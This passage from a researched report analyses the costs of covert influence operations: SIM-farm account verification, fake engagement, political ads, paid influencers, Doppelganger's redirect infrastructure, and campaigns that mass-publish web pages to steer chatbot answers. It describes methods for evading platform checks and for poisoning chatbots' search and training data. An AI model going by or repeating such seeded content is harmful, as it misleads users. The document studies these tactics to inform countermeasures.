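All these figures leave out pictures, video, research and reports. These take 25% of the client's payment in a firm's middle budget, so a model that halved their cost would save another 12.5%, slightly more than the saving on writing. Nobody has measured such a reduction, but at SDA, designers may now have more to lose from AI than commentators do.

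## How hard is it to get fake accounts and keep them?

A new American account costs about 26 cents to verify. It costs many times more to keep the account open and make it look like it belongs to a real person, and most of the extra cost is labour.

### From SIM card to established persona

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, assuming that a phone number belongs to a person. Vendors in the SMS verification market sell a way past this check. The larger ones run SIM farms, receive the code for the customer and pass it on for a fee. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Vendors recover the price of the card by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from selling them for all the others.

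Some vendors use virtual numbers, which are cheap but often carry data showing that they come from a business provider, and many platforms have learned to block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards are harder to tell apart from an ordinary customer's. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% with another. They attributed much of the gap to the difference between virtual numbers and physical cards.

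Some phone numbers for verifying fake accounts are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined public websites that display texts sent to disposable numbers. Since 2018, the number of messages used to create fake accounts had grown from thousands a year to millions. Some of the sites' operators seemed to have strong ties to sellers of accounts that are already verified.

A newly verified account has no history, so some sellers post from it regularly and collect followers before selling it. DarkOwl, a company that monitors darknet markets, has described this practice.

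Operators can avoid SIM farms by paying people to open accounts. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who got 2,290 YouTube accounts from freelancers for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Detection methods that look for one person behind many accounts would probably miss these because a different person opened each one. Some clients gave themselves away by making every freelancer use the same password.

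Buying a ready-made fake account can cost less than verifying a new one. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found basic fake accounts on Instagram and X for about one euro cent each in late 2025. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube accounts cost 7 to 9 cents. The Cambridge researchers found that verifying an Instagram or X account costs ten US cents on average.

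Shared phone numbers may explain part of the difference. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, model the cost like this:

cost per account = K ÷ m + c

When one SIM card verifies several accounts on a platform, the cost of each account is the card's price divided by the number of accounts, plus whatever each account needs for itself, such as an email address. In 2013 and 2014, a card cost 14 to 42 cents, and the separate expenses for a Google account were about 0.6 cents. With five accounts on each card, an account cost between 3.4 and 9 cents, compared with 14.6 cents for an account with its own purchased code. Anyone who assumed one number per account would have overestimated the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Sellers at the time charged as little as 8.5 cents for a phone-verified Google account, so they must have used each number for several accounts or had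 a cheaper source.

### A daily price for verification

The best current price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of account verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues introduced it in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025). They identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and used four at a time to calculate the index. Their analysis covers the year to late July 2025.

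| Country, across all platforms | Average price | Platform, across all countries | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

These are asking prices, although vendors who post them for automatic purchase have less room to exaggerate than a contractor pitching to a president. COTSI's *Methodology* says the averages give more weight to verifications with more stock. Because stock is what vendors haven't yet sold, a large supply of cheap virtual numbers that seldom work could lower an average.

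### Do elections push prices up?

The researchers also examined the price of verifying accounts on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

They think influence operations probably caused the rise. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. This explanation correctly predicts which platforms showed a rise.

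Other buyers could produce the same pattern. Honest campaigns and marketing agencies also send more messages before a vote, fraudsters may pose as parties or charities, and citizens may want anonymous accounts for talking about politics. Vendors might also raise prices because they expect more demand. A general shortage of SIM cards is a less likely cause, since it should also have raised the price of Facebook verifications in the same countries. But if WhatsApp and Telegram tightened their checks before elections, fewer numbers would work and prices would rise without any new customers.

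Sales figures would help separate these explanations. Extra demand should increase the number of verifications sold, while tighter checks should reduce it. COTSI records price and stock, and stock would probably fall in both cases. To tell influence operations from other buyers, someone would also have to trace a sample of the accounts and see what they posted.

Dek says state-level operators are hard to see in these markets because they often have their own closed infrastructure, but suspects that they outsource some work to smaller sellers. The index may therefore be a better guide to contractors and small buyers than to intelligence services. In any case, the increase is too small to deter anyone, adding about $150 to the price of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

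### What a working account costs

Ten thousand American verifications cost about $2,600. The Israeli network that Meta removed in 2026 had 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts. At the average prices for those platforms, its operators could verify the same number of new accounts for about $122, but they could not replace the old accounts' history or followers that cheaply.

A better measure is the cost of each account that lasts:

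cost per surviving account = (entry cost + upkeep) ÷ survival rate

The entry cost of an account is the price of a verification divided by the share of verifications that work. Upkeep is what the operator spends on each account until it disappears or the period ends. Because the operator also pays for accounts that the platform removes, the cost per surviving account is entry cost plus upkeep, divided by the survival rate.

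Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues have the best recent data on how long fake accounts survive. Between September and November 2025, they bought likes, comments and other engagement for their own posts and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. The average counts each of seven platforms equally, and the Russian network VKontakte, which removed 96%, raises it. X removed 82%, YouTube and Bluesky 55% each, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%.

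Accounts that sell likes in bulk are easier to spot than a persona that comments twice a week, so a careful operator may lose fewer accounts. The researchers also opened four accounts on each platform to publish the posts that received the fake engagement. After two months, Bluesky had removed all four and X had removed two, but the sample is too small to estimate a removal rate.

Suppose a firm buys 10,000 American verifications at 26 cents each and 90% of them work, giving it 9,000 accounts. It loses the same fraction of its remaining accounts each week, and half of the 9,000 are left after five weeks. Upkeep is $1 a week for each account still open, which covers ten minutes of work at $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, and 9 cents for technical costs. The ten minutes and the 9 cents are guesses.

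Each account needs an average of 3.9 weeks of upkeep, so the firm spends about $34,800 on upkeep and $2,600 on verifications. The 4,500 accounts that survive cost $8.30 each, 32 times the price of a verification. If real people see posts from only one in five of them, each account that reaches real people costs about $41.50.

| Change to the example | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|
| None | $8.30 |
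| Verification costs twice as much (52 cents) | $8.88 |
| Verification costs as much as in Japan ($4.93) | $18.68 |
| The platform removes 82% of accounts, as X did | $17.30 |
| A model reduces upkeep to 25 cents a week | $2.51 |
| Upkeep is 25 cents and verification costs $4.93 | $12.89 |

Doubling the price of a verification barely changes the total cost because entry accounts for only 7% of it. A model that takes over most of the upkeep changes the total far more. The 25-cent figure assumes that the model cuts upkeep labour by 83%, the middle estimate for writing, and that technical costs stay the same. Nobody has measured that cut, but operators have already used models to run personas.

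Cheaper upkeep also raises the share of the total cost that goes to getting an account, from 7% to 23%. Rules that raise the price of a SIM card may therefore deter an automated operation more than one that employs people to look after its accounts.

### Attempts to make accounts scarce

Suspending a seller's stock can work very well for a few days. In 2013 Kurt Thomas and colleagues worked with Twitter to find and disable several million accounts that belonged to 27 sellers. About 90% of the accounts the researchers ordered immediately afterwards arrived already suspended, but two weeks later that share had fallen to 54%.

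Maleki and colleagues report that the price of phone-verified Google accounts had fallen by 30% to 40% while sellers were making heavy use of free internet phone numbers. The price recovered after Google penalised registrations that used numbers from the providers sellers abused most. The penalties apparently caused the recovery, but they did not close the market.

The largest police action so far took place in Latvia on 10 October 2025, with Europol's support. According to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*, officers seized 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, along with five servers and two websites. The service that used them offered phone numbers from more than 80 countries and worked with over 160 online services. Police estimate that it helped customers create about 50 million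 accounts.

If each of the 40,000 SIM cards had opened one account on each of 160 services, the total would be 6.4 million. To reach 50 million, the operators must have used about eight sets of cards or verified several accounts on the same service with each number. Seizing the cards a farm holds on one day therefore removes only some of those it uses over its lifetime, though the equipment and staff are harder to replace.

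The known victims suffered fraud, not political manipulation. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) lists fake shops, investment scams and scammers who posed on WhatsApp as a victim's son or daughter. An influence-for-hire firm could have bought from the same service, but neither agency mentions one. The Cambridge analysis ends in July 2025, so it can't show whether the raid raised prices.

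People who run fake accounts also need internet addresses that don't all trace back to the same office. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes an action in March against a service that allegedly rented such addresses in 102 countries to criminals.

SMS-Activate, which The Jerusalem Post named as one of the four vendors in the Cambridge study, has since closed. According to VerifySMS's *The SMS-Activate Shutdown*, the site disappeared on 22 December 2025, 11 days after the university announced the study, without warning or refunding customers. The reason is unknown. By May 2026, according to News Anarchist (2026), another service was claiming to use "the same infrastructure". Both sources are weak, and a new seller has an obvious reason to claim an old one's reputation. If the claim is true, most of the supply survived the closure.

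Russia has banned people from registering accounts for others. The University of Cambridge reports that by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia still sold numbers from other countries. The law changed which numbers were for sale, but operators targeting Germany or France don't need Russian ones.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, bans equipment known as SIM farms. The bill defined a SIM farm as a device that can make calls or send texts and holds more than four SIM cards at once, according to techUK's *The Crime and Policing Bill Explained*. The Home Office's *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business* describes two offences, supplying a SIM farm and possessing one, with exceptions for people who have a good reason. Offenders in England and Wales face an unlimited fine. The government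 planned to start the ban six months after the Act became law, which would be the end of October 2026, too recently for much evidence of its effect.

A ban's weakness is that farms can use British cards from outside Britain. The Latvian service held cards from many countries in one place. A ban might still help by forcing farms to ship cards abroad and pay for roaming. British verifications cost only ten cents, so even a small extra expense should show up in COTSI's daily prices.

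### Identity checks and limits on each number

Japan and Australia have the highest prices in the Cambridge team's published comparison, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. The comparison can't show how much each contributes. Prices before and after a country introduced an ID rule would be better evidence. ID rules also harm honest people, such as dissidents who need an anonymous phone number.

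On most platforms, a buyer can avoid the Japanese price by using an American or British number. The researchers suggest that platforms label each account with its country of origin, as X has begun to do. It would then be harder to pass off an account as Japanese without paying for a Japanese number. But many of the vendors they studied already sell ways around such labels, and labels would do little to protect American voters while American numbers cost 26 cents.

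Limiting how many accounts one number can open is a more precise measure. In Maleki and colleagues' example, an operator needs 60 accounts and can buy SIM cards that support five accounts each for 42 cents apiece. The total cost is $5.38. If the platform allows only three accounts per number, sharing no longer saves anything and the total rises to $8.74, while someone opening a single account pays the same as before. Raising the price of a SIM card by one cent would add only 12 cents to the operator's original total.

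Limiting the number of accounts per phone number works only if the limit is low enough, and Google doesn't publish its limit. A low limit would also make it harder for families who share a phone to open accounts, and it wouldn't stop someone from using the same SIM card to open accounts on hundreds of other platforms.

### Varied text and a believable past

A language model can write a year's worth of plausible posts for an account in a few minutes, but it can't change the date the account was created. An operator who wants an account with a year-long posting history has to have someone maintain it for that year or buy an existing one. Models make accounts cheaper to maintain by writing their posts, so an operator can afford to keep more of them ready for future clients.

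Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts with GPT-4o, added pictures of a consistent character and published on all seven platforms without human help after the initial set-up. They also had the company Cyabra compare fake accounts from 2018–2023 with those from 2024–2025. The older accounts mostly interacted with each other, while the newer ones used fewer hashtags and commented under posts by journalists and influencers in language that suited the conversation. In discussions of the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles to be fake.

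These findings fit the idea that models help accounts blend in, but they don't measure how long the accounts lasted. Cyabra sells detection, and its comparison includes only the accounts it detected. It gives no error rate for the 22%, and that omission matters more now that fake accounts supposedly look like real ones.

The researchers also bought equal amounts of fake engagement for machine-written and human-written posts. The engagement arrived sooner on the machine-written posts on X and Instagram, and sooner on the human-written ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The researchers suggest that those last three platforms may be better at spotting automated content, but the delay could just as easily come from the vendors. The test tracked the delivered likes and comments but not whether the accounts that wrote the posts survived.

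Looking for machine-written text is a poor way to find fake accounts, because so many real people now write with a model's help. Even a good detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones. If 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the real ones, it will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones. The platform could not suspend every flagged account without further evidence.

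That evidence usually comes from behaviour. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend studying the timing of posts, relationships between accounts and whole conversations. Maleki and colleagues point out that sharing a phone number makes accounts cheaper but can also help a platform link them, so an operator who puts five accounts on one SIM card risks losing all five at once. Models can help platforms sort through this evidence, but published research does not show how much.

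The rise in removals from 13% to 50% suggests that platforms got better at removing cheap engagement accounts during a year when language models improved quickly. But these accounts mostly don't need to write anything clever, so the result is weak evidence about carefully maintained personas.

### Accounts as a chokepoint

There are hundreds of cheap offers for verification but few big suppliers. In COTSI's traffic figures for March to May 2023, the largest of the 17 vendors had about 44% of the visits and the top three had 75%. The researchers suspected several of the others of reselling. Closing two or three large vendors at the same time might therefore cause a shortage.

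Any disruption to the supply of fake accounts would probably be short. Customers can move to another vendor, pay freelancers or buy finished accounts, and sellers of Twitter accounts were recovering within two weeks. A hired operation also needs far fewer accounts than a fraud ring. The 256 accounts that commented on Scottish politics would cost about $26 to verify with British phone numbers, so even a tenfold price rise would add about $230 to the client's bill.

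Accounts with a history are harder to replace, and the platform that hosts them can remove them without the help of foreign police. Some platforms remove accounts faster than others. In the worked example, an account that lasts five weeks costs $5.43 at TikTok's removal rate and $17.30 at X's. Charging Japanese prices for verification on TikTok would raise the $5.43 only to $10.83. If a language model does most of the upkeep, though, the Japanese price has the larger effect. It raises the cost from $1.58 to $6.99, while X's removal rate raises it to $5.53. These costs don't include the followers lost when an account is removed.

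## How do operators get their content seen, and who can stop it?

A new fake account has no followers, so its operator has to find readers elsewhere. Operators buy fake engagement and advertisements, pay people or publications that already have an audience, and copy news brands that readers trust. Some have also begun writing for chatbots, hoping the chatbots will repeat the message to their users. Operators spend most of their money for reach on access to an audience, so cheaper text saves them little, except perhaps when they write for chatbots.

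### Bought likes, views and comments

Engagement sellers charge the least, but they mostly sell activity by other fake accounts. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has bought from them regularly since 2019. In its 2025 test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ordered engagement from ten sellers for 126 non-political posts. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views for a reported €252. (Their summary gives the same sum for a separate advertising test, so one of the two may be a mistake.)

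On X, €10 bought 156,000 views. In the 2022/23 edition of the test, which COTSI cites, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment therefore cost 5 cents, 50 times as much as a like. Of these products, only comments need writing, so only they could become much cheaper through the use of a language model. In the 2025 advertising test, 17,442 comments cost €121, or about 0.7 cents each. Cheaper writing may explain part of the fall, but so may over-delivery, since sellers on Instagram supplied more than three times as many comments as the researchers ordered.

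Platforms did better than in earlier years. Within 72 hours, sellers had delivered about 76.5% of the engagement ordered, down from 96% in 2024. The researchers then checked how much of it was still online after four weeks.

| Platform | Still online, 2024 | Still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% |
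| TikTok | Almost 100% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 100% |

Four weeks is a long time in an election campaign. Even on X, a client who needed a post to look popular for only two days would probably have got what they paid for.

No platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts the researchers reported, and X removed only 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of posts that the researchers showed it directly, but left similar activity on posts they hadn't shown it.

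The test did not count how many real users saw the posts, so it can't show whether bought engagement leads a platform to recommend a post to more real users.

### Facebook advertisements

Operators can reach real people through advertisements without having any followers, because the platform delivers the ads. The Social Design Agency's leaked files contain 480 screenshots of its Facebook advertising accounts from May to July 2022. According to CheckFirst, the advertising campaigns used at least 170 fake accounts to target Germany and Italy. They cost at least $48,000, appeared 15.2 million times and drew 74,000 clicks to propaganda sites. The average price was $3.22 per thousand impressions and about 65 cents per click.

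CheckFirst then applied the 2022 prices to more than 8,000 advertisements that ran in France, Germany, Italy and Poland between August 2023 and October 2024. It estimated that they cost about $331,000 and drew 192,000 clicks, although its summary gives 123,000. At $3.22 per thousand appearances, that budget would have bought about 103 million appearances over the 15 months. The campaign was large for a covert operation, but the four countries have nearly 250 million people, so its advertisements would have appeared less than once per person on average.

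A language model could save little of this money. Each advertisement cost about $40 to run, and writing the text would have added less than 4%, even at the Internet Research Agency's highest labour cost of $1.52 per post. The cartoons and the articles behind the links took more work, and the minutes of a June 2023 staff meeting mention using ChatGPT to make memes and cartoons. But the firm could show the same cartoon many times, and it had to pay Meta each time.

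Meta's rules should have stopped many of these advertisements. Political advertisers in the EU had to verify their identity and label their advertisements, but Meta relied on them to declare that the content was political. Meta also accepted whatever name they gave for the person paying. Some typed a full stop, a single digit or the word "Fake". Others used names that look randomly generated, such as "Prof. Abdullah Schulist".

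Meta's review of the content also missed a great deal. Two days after the Hamas attack of October 2023, when Meta had known about the campaign for a year, it approved advertisements accusing Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists. The advertisements reached more than 237,000 accounts. In November it approved a cartoon showing German taxpayers throwing money into a Ukrainian soldier's grave, and over the following weekend it approved 34 more copies.

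Meta was often late to act against other advertisers too. Campaign for Accountability's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* (2025) identifies 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on political advertisements, far more than the Social Design Agency's budget, and reports that Meta often disabled them only after they had spent substantial sums.

The checks eventually caused the firm trouble. In June 2024, its staff complained that political advertising in Germany had become impossible, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. CheckFirst knows of no German ban that would explain this. The firm discussed using less political content and pictures without links. These changes would presumably make each advertisement less useful to the client, even if Meta approved it.

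Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that advertising was still open to fake accounts in late 2025. They bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, and used an ordinary fake account on X. For €130, their advertisements got 206,234 views and 200 likes. They left the Russian network VKontakte out of this test because its advertisers must pass complicated government-run identity checks. Strict checks can therefore keep out a buyer with a small budget, but the Russian government also uses digital identity to control its critics.

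### How Storm-1516 borrows an audience

Storm-1516, the Russian operation for which John Mark Dougan ran fake news sites, reaches much of its audience through people and publications it does not own. Viginum studied 77 of its operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Almost half attacked Ukraine or its leaders, and at least 20 concerned elections in Europe and the United States.

A typical operation began with a video of a supposed whistleblower or journalist. In more than half of the 77 cases, the operators seem to have hired amateur actors to appear on screen or read the script. A disposable social media account published the story first in 45 cases, and Dougan's network of sites and accounts did so in at least 18. From March 2024, the operators increasingly had influencers or foreign outlets publish the story first, which brought in those publishers' own readers.

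The operators then tried to make the story look like independent news. In at least half of the operations, a publication outside Russia, most often in Africa or the Middle East, ran an article about the story. Viginum is highly confident that the operators paid for these articles. At least seven carried labels such as "sponsored" or appeared in a section for paid content. One false story claimed that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. A Kenyan site ran it as sponsored content, and The South African later admitted taking about €620 from an intermediary to publish an article on the same claim.

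Finally, pro-Russian commentators, Dougan's sites and paid accounts on X spread the story, often citing the foreign article as their source. The owner of one American account admitted receiving $100 to post a video that falsely showed Haitians voting illegally. Simeon Boikov, an Australian pro-Russian activist, had paid the owner about ten times, first for memes and later for political material. Russian embassies and state media also picked up some of the stories.

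As on DC Weekly, Dougan's network used language models mostly to rewrite news articles, which filled the pages of its more than 290 sites. The false stories needed actors, intermediaries and people with followers. Recorded Future (2025) judged that, even with the network running its own models, its methods had changed little and its reach, resilience and credibility had improved only marginally.

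The operation has still grown by visible measures. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts 34 false claims by Storm-1516 about France and Germany since January 2025, up from 12 in all of 2024. They appeared in 175,000 posts and articles and drew 274 million views on X.

That is an average of about 8 million views per claim. At the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid, anyone could have bought all 274 million for about €17,600. There is no evidence that the operators did so, and the influencers certainly have some real followers. But a count that someone could fake so cheaply, and that includes repeat visits by real people, is weak evidence of reach.

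### Paying commentators

Famous commentators charge far more than the owner of an anonymous X account. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two RT employees with secretly financing an American video company. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies the company as Tenet Media. According to the indictment, one commentator's contract provided $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and another commentator charged $100,000 per video.

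RT sent a U.S. company about $9.7 million in ten months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted For Covertly Funding And Directing U.S. Company*. The company published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. That comes to about $4,900 per video, or 61 cents per YouTube view. The cost per view across all platforms was lower because the company also posted on TikTok, Instagram and X. These are allegations, and both defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

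RT already employed a newsroom, so it evidently did not need better writing. Prosecutors say it wanted American voices and some control over what they covered. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one of the defendants asked a founder of the company to focus on blaming Ukraine and the United States. A language model could have written that script for almost nothing, but it could not have supplied a presenter whom viewers already trusted.

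Contracts filed under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act show prices for declared work. Two recent contracts cover campaigns for the Israeli government through Havas, a French public relations group. JTA's *Israel's secret Esther Project* (2025) reports that one contractor, Bridges Partners, founded in June 2025, soon received nearly $200,000 to recruit and coordinate American influencers.

The widely repeated price of about $7,000 per post does not appear in the filing. Truthout's *Influencers Are Being Paid $7K Per Post* explains that the figure comes from dividing a total payment of roughly $553,000 by the 75 to 90 posts the firm expected, which gives $6,143 to $7,372 each. Some of that money may have gone to other expenses or stayed with an intermediary. Nobody has published the posts' view counts, because the influencers' names are not public.

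The firm registered, but its influencers apparently did not. Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* reports that none of the 14 to 18 people involved seemed to have acknowledged the work after five months. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, argues that the law required each of them to register too. A campaign can therefore be disclosed to the government without its audience knowing that the posts were paid for.

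Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, had the larger contract. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that it was worth $6 million through the end of 2025. Each month the firm had to produce at least 100 original pieces and 5,000 variants, and deliver at least 50 million paid impressions. If it met those minimums for four months, the client paid at most $30 per thousand impressions, including the cost of making the material. A language model could produce 50 versions of a script almost for free, but the firm would still have to pay for the 50 million impressions.

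The contract later grew to $9 million, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026). A form Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists a written contract with Havas. The client evidently wanted more, but that doesn't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind.

### Borrowing a newspaper's name

Copying a trusted news site costs less than hiring a commentator, since the operator doesn't pay the newspaper. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russia's use of this tactic against the West rose 850% in a year. An increase that large can come from a small starting number, so the 34 claims above are a better guide to scale.

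The copied name makes an article more believable but does not bring readers to it, so the operators still have to spread links. Platforms block the addresses of known fake sites. In *Inside Doppelganger* (July 2024), Bernhard, Hock and Thust used an analysis by Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics group, to trace how the Social Design Agency's campaign dealt with this blocking. Their example was a false article, made to look like one from the German weekly Der Spiegel, that claimed Germany had frozen pensions to pay for weapons for Ukraine.

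Fake accounts on X posted links to the campaign's thousands of disposable domains. These redirected readers to a second group of domains, about a tenth as large, which sent them on to one of four others. Software there checked each reader's location and sent readers in Germany to the false article and everyone else to an unrelated site. The campaign could keep running when it lost disposable domains because they held none of its content.

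Several of the companies that kept this running were in Europe. A London company, registered in the name of an 18-year-old, hosted hundreds of the disposable domains. Some of the traffic passed through Aurologic, a German company. The four domains belonged to one customer of the Finnish subsidiary of Hetzner, a large German hosting company. The location software came from Estonia. The fake Spiegel site was hosted in Malaysia, where European authorities have little power.

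Each company gave a reason for not acting. Aurologic's owner saw on his screen that the link led through his network, but said "the authorities have to contact us". Hetzner said that its customer was not under sanctions and promised to act if the allegations proved true. The Estonian authority responsible for enforcing sanctions had not yet examined the campaign's infrastructure. Qurium's early findings had been circulating in at least two governments since the spring, including in Germany's foreign and interior ministries.

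Bernhard and colleagues thought that cutting off the one Hetzner customer would stop the whole campaign, but probably only until the operators rerouted the traffic. They were likely right that the interruption would be temporary. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that the network has operated continuously since 2022.

Language models can fill a copied site with articles in good German, which makes the copy more convincing. They don't make domains or servers cheaper, and they don't stop a platform from blocking a link.

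### Writing for chatbots

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from the web in two ways. Its maker trains the model on enormous amounts of online text, so a claim that appears on many pages may affect what the model writes. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and summarise what they find. An operator can influence search results within days, while new training data affects only future models.

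Cheap text could matter most when the target is a chatbot, because programs that collect web pages may copy thousands of nearly identical articles that no person would read through. NewsGuard describes Russian campaigns that mass-produce content to get pro-Kremlin claims into chatbots' answers. Private firms also sell this service. Clock Tower X's contract, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, promises "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

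The best-known Russian example is the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing about 3.6 million articles a year. At the prices Williams and colleagues used, people would have charged $54 million to write that many articles, while an operator could have generated them with its own copy of Llama 3 for $108,000. But the network mostly copied and translated existing material, which was already cheap. A model's main contribution would therefore be to reword the copies, making them harder for search engines and model makers to discard as duplicates.

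Tests differ on how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

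The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about false claims it already knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts imitated someone trying to produce propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots mainly turned to the network when reliable outlets had written little about a subject. If so, an operator can most easily influence the answers to questions that few people ask. Developers have since replaced all the models in both tests, so neither percentage applies to today's chatbots.

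The only published test of whether chatbots cite Clock Tower X's sites is small. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that its journalists could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them. A chatbot might still absorb a site's wording without citing it, and a few prompts could easily miss an occasional citation. A better test would ask the same questions many times before and after the sites appeared, and compare the answers with those on a subject the firm had not targeted.

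### What does a real reader cost?

No operator has published how many real people it reached, so the table compares prices per thousand recorded views or impressions. The last column describes who may have generated each count.

| Channel | Price and count | Cost per thousand | Who the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought views on X, 2025 | €10 for 156,000 views | €0.06 | Fake activity |
| Test advertisements, 2025 | €130 for 206,234 views | €0.63 | Probably people, but nobody checked |
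| Social Design Agency's Facebook advertisements, 2022 | $48,000 for 15.2 million impressions | About $3.20 | Facebook users, some of them several times |
| Clock Tower X, 2025 | $6 million for at least 200 million impressions | Up to $30 | Promised impressions, with production included |
| Tenet Media, 2023–24 | $9.7 million for 16 million YouTube views | About $606 | YouTube viewers only |

The Social Design Agency paid about 65 cents per click on its advertisements, and RT allegedly paid 61 cents per YouTube view of Tenet's videos, so the two methods cost about the same. A click is a fair comparison with a video view because the person has usually chosen to look. Advertisements look almost 200 times cheaper than the videos if every showing is counted, but most people scroll past them. Viewers may also have spent longer with a commentator they liked than with a fake newspaper article.

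Paid posts can only go in the table if someone publishes their view counts. To match the Social Design Agency's price per thousand views, a $100 post would need about 31,000 real views and a $7,000 post about 2.2 million. Some influencers can easily get 31,000 views, but 2.2 million would be unusually high for most people.

Public readership figures are also missing for placed articles and copied news sites. The South African received €620 for publishing the article, but there is no public count of how many people read it.

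### Who could cut off the audience?

Advertising systems come closest to a good chokepoint. A few companies sell most online advertising. They approve each advertisement before anyone sees it, and taking payment gives them another chance to check who the customer is. The Social Design Agency's trouble in Germany shows that an operator can't always get around these checks. But many operations hardly advertise. The Israeli network that Meta removed in 2026 spent only about $100 on advertising, so even perfect checks on advertisers would have made no difference there.

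Social media platforms control more of the ways to reach people, since operators need them for fake engagement, comments and links as well. An operator who wants to reach French voters on TikTok can't simply replace TikTok. The platform can also limit how widely it recommends a suspicious post while it investigates, which harms an honest user less than a suspension would. But platforms are not always willing or able to look for manipulation. TikTok, for example, cleaned up only the posts that researchers had pointed out. Platforms also differ so much in how well they stop fake engagement that an operator can move its cheap engagement from X to Instagram.

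Operators are hard to stop through influencers and small publications because there are so many of them. If one account owner refuses $100, another will probably accept. Commentators who can charge $100,000 per video are much scarcer, and they have reputations to protect and contracts that a prosecutor can examine. A rule requiring people to disclose who pays them would probably work better on these commentators than on anonymous accounts.

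Only a few companies make chatbots, and they can exclude a network's sites from both search and training data. They can't easily spot every new site, but they can favour sources with an established record. This would remove much of the benefit of publishing millions of cheap pages, though it would also put small honest publishers at some disadvantage.

Hosting companies fall somewhere in between. Operators have plenty of hosts to choose from and can move a website within hours. The four domains in Finland were a bottleneck in 2024, but investigators needed weeks to find them, and the operators would have learned from a single removal which part of their system to change. Acting at the same time against the domains, the companies behind the disposable links and the final host would probably have kept the campaign offline for longer.

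It is easy to misjudge how long such an interruption lasts. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, and viral posts claimed that Russian accounts in Western political communities had stopped posting. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that accounts in communities around Germany's AfD party published 40,365 posts on the Sunday of the third strike, only 4% fewer than a week earlier. Their Sunday totals had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The most widely cited chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network, most of which comes from its search engine's own software, and did not count social media accounts.

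## Can payment controls, sanctions and exposure stop the sellers?

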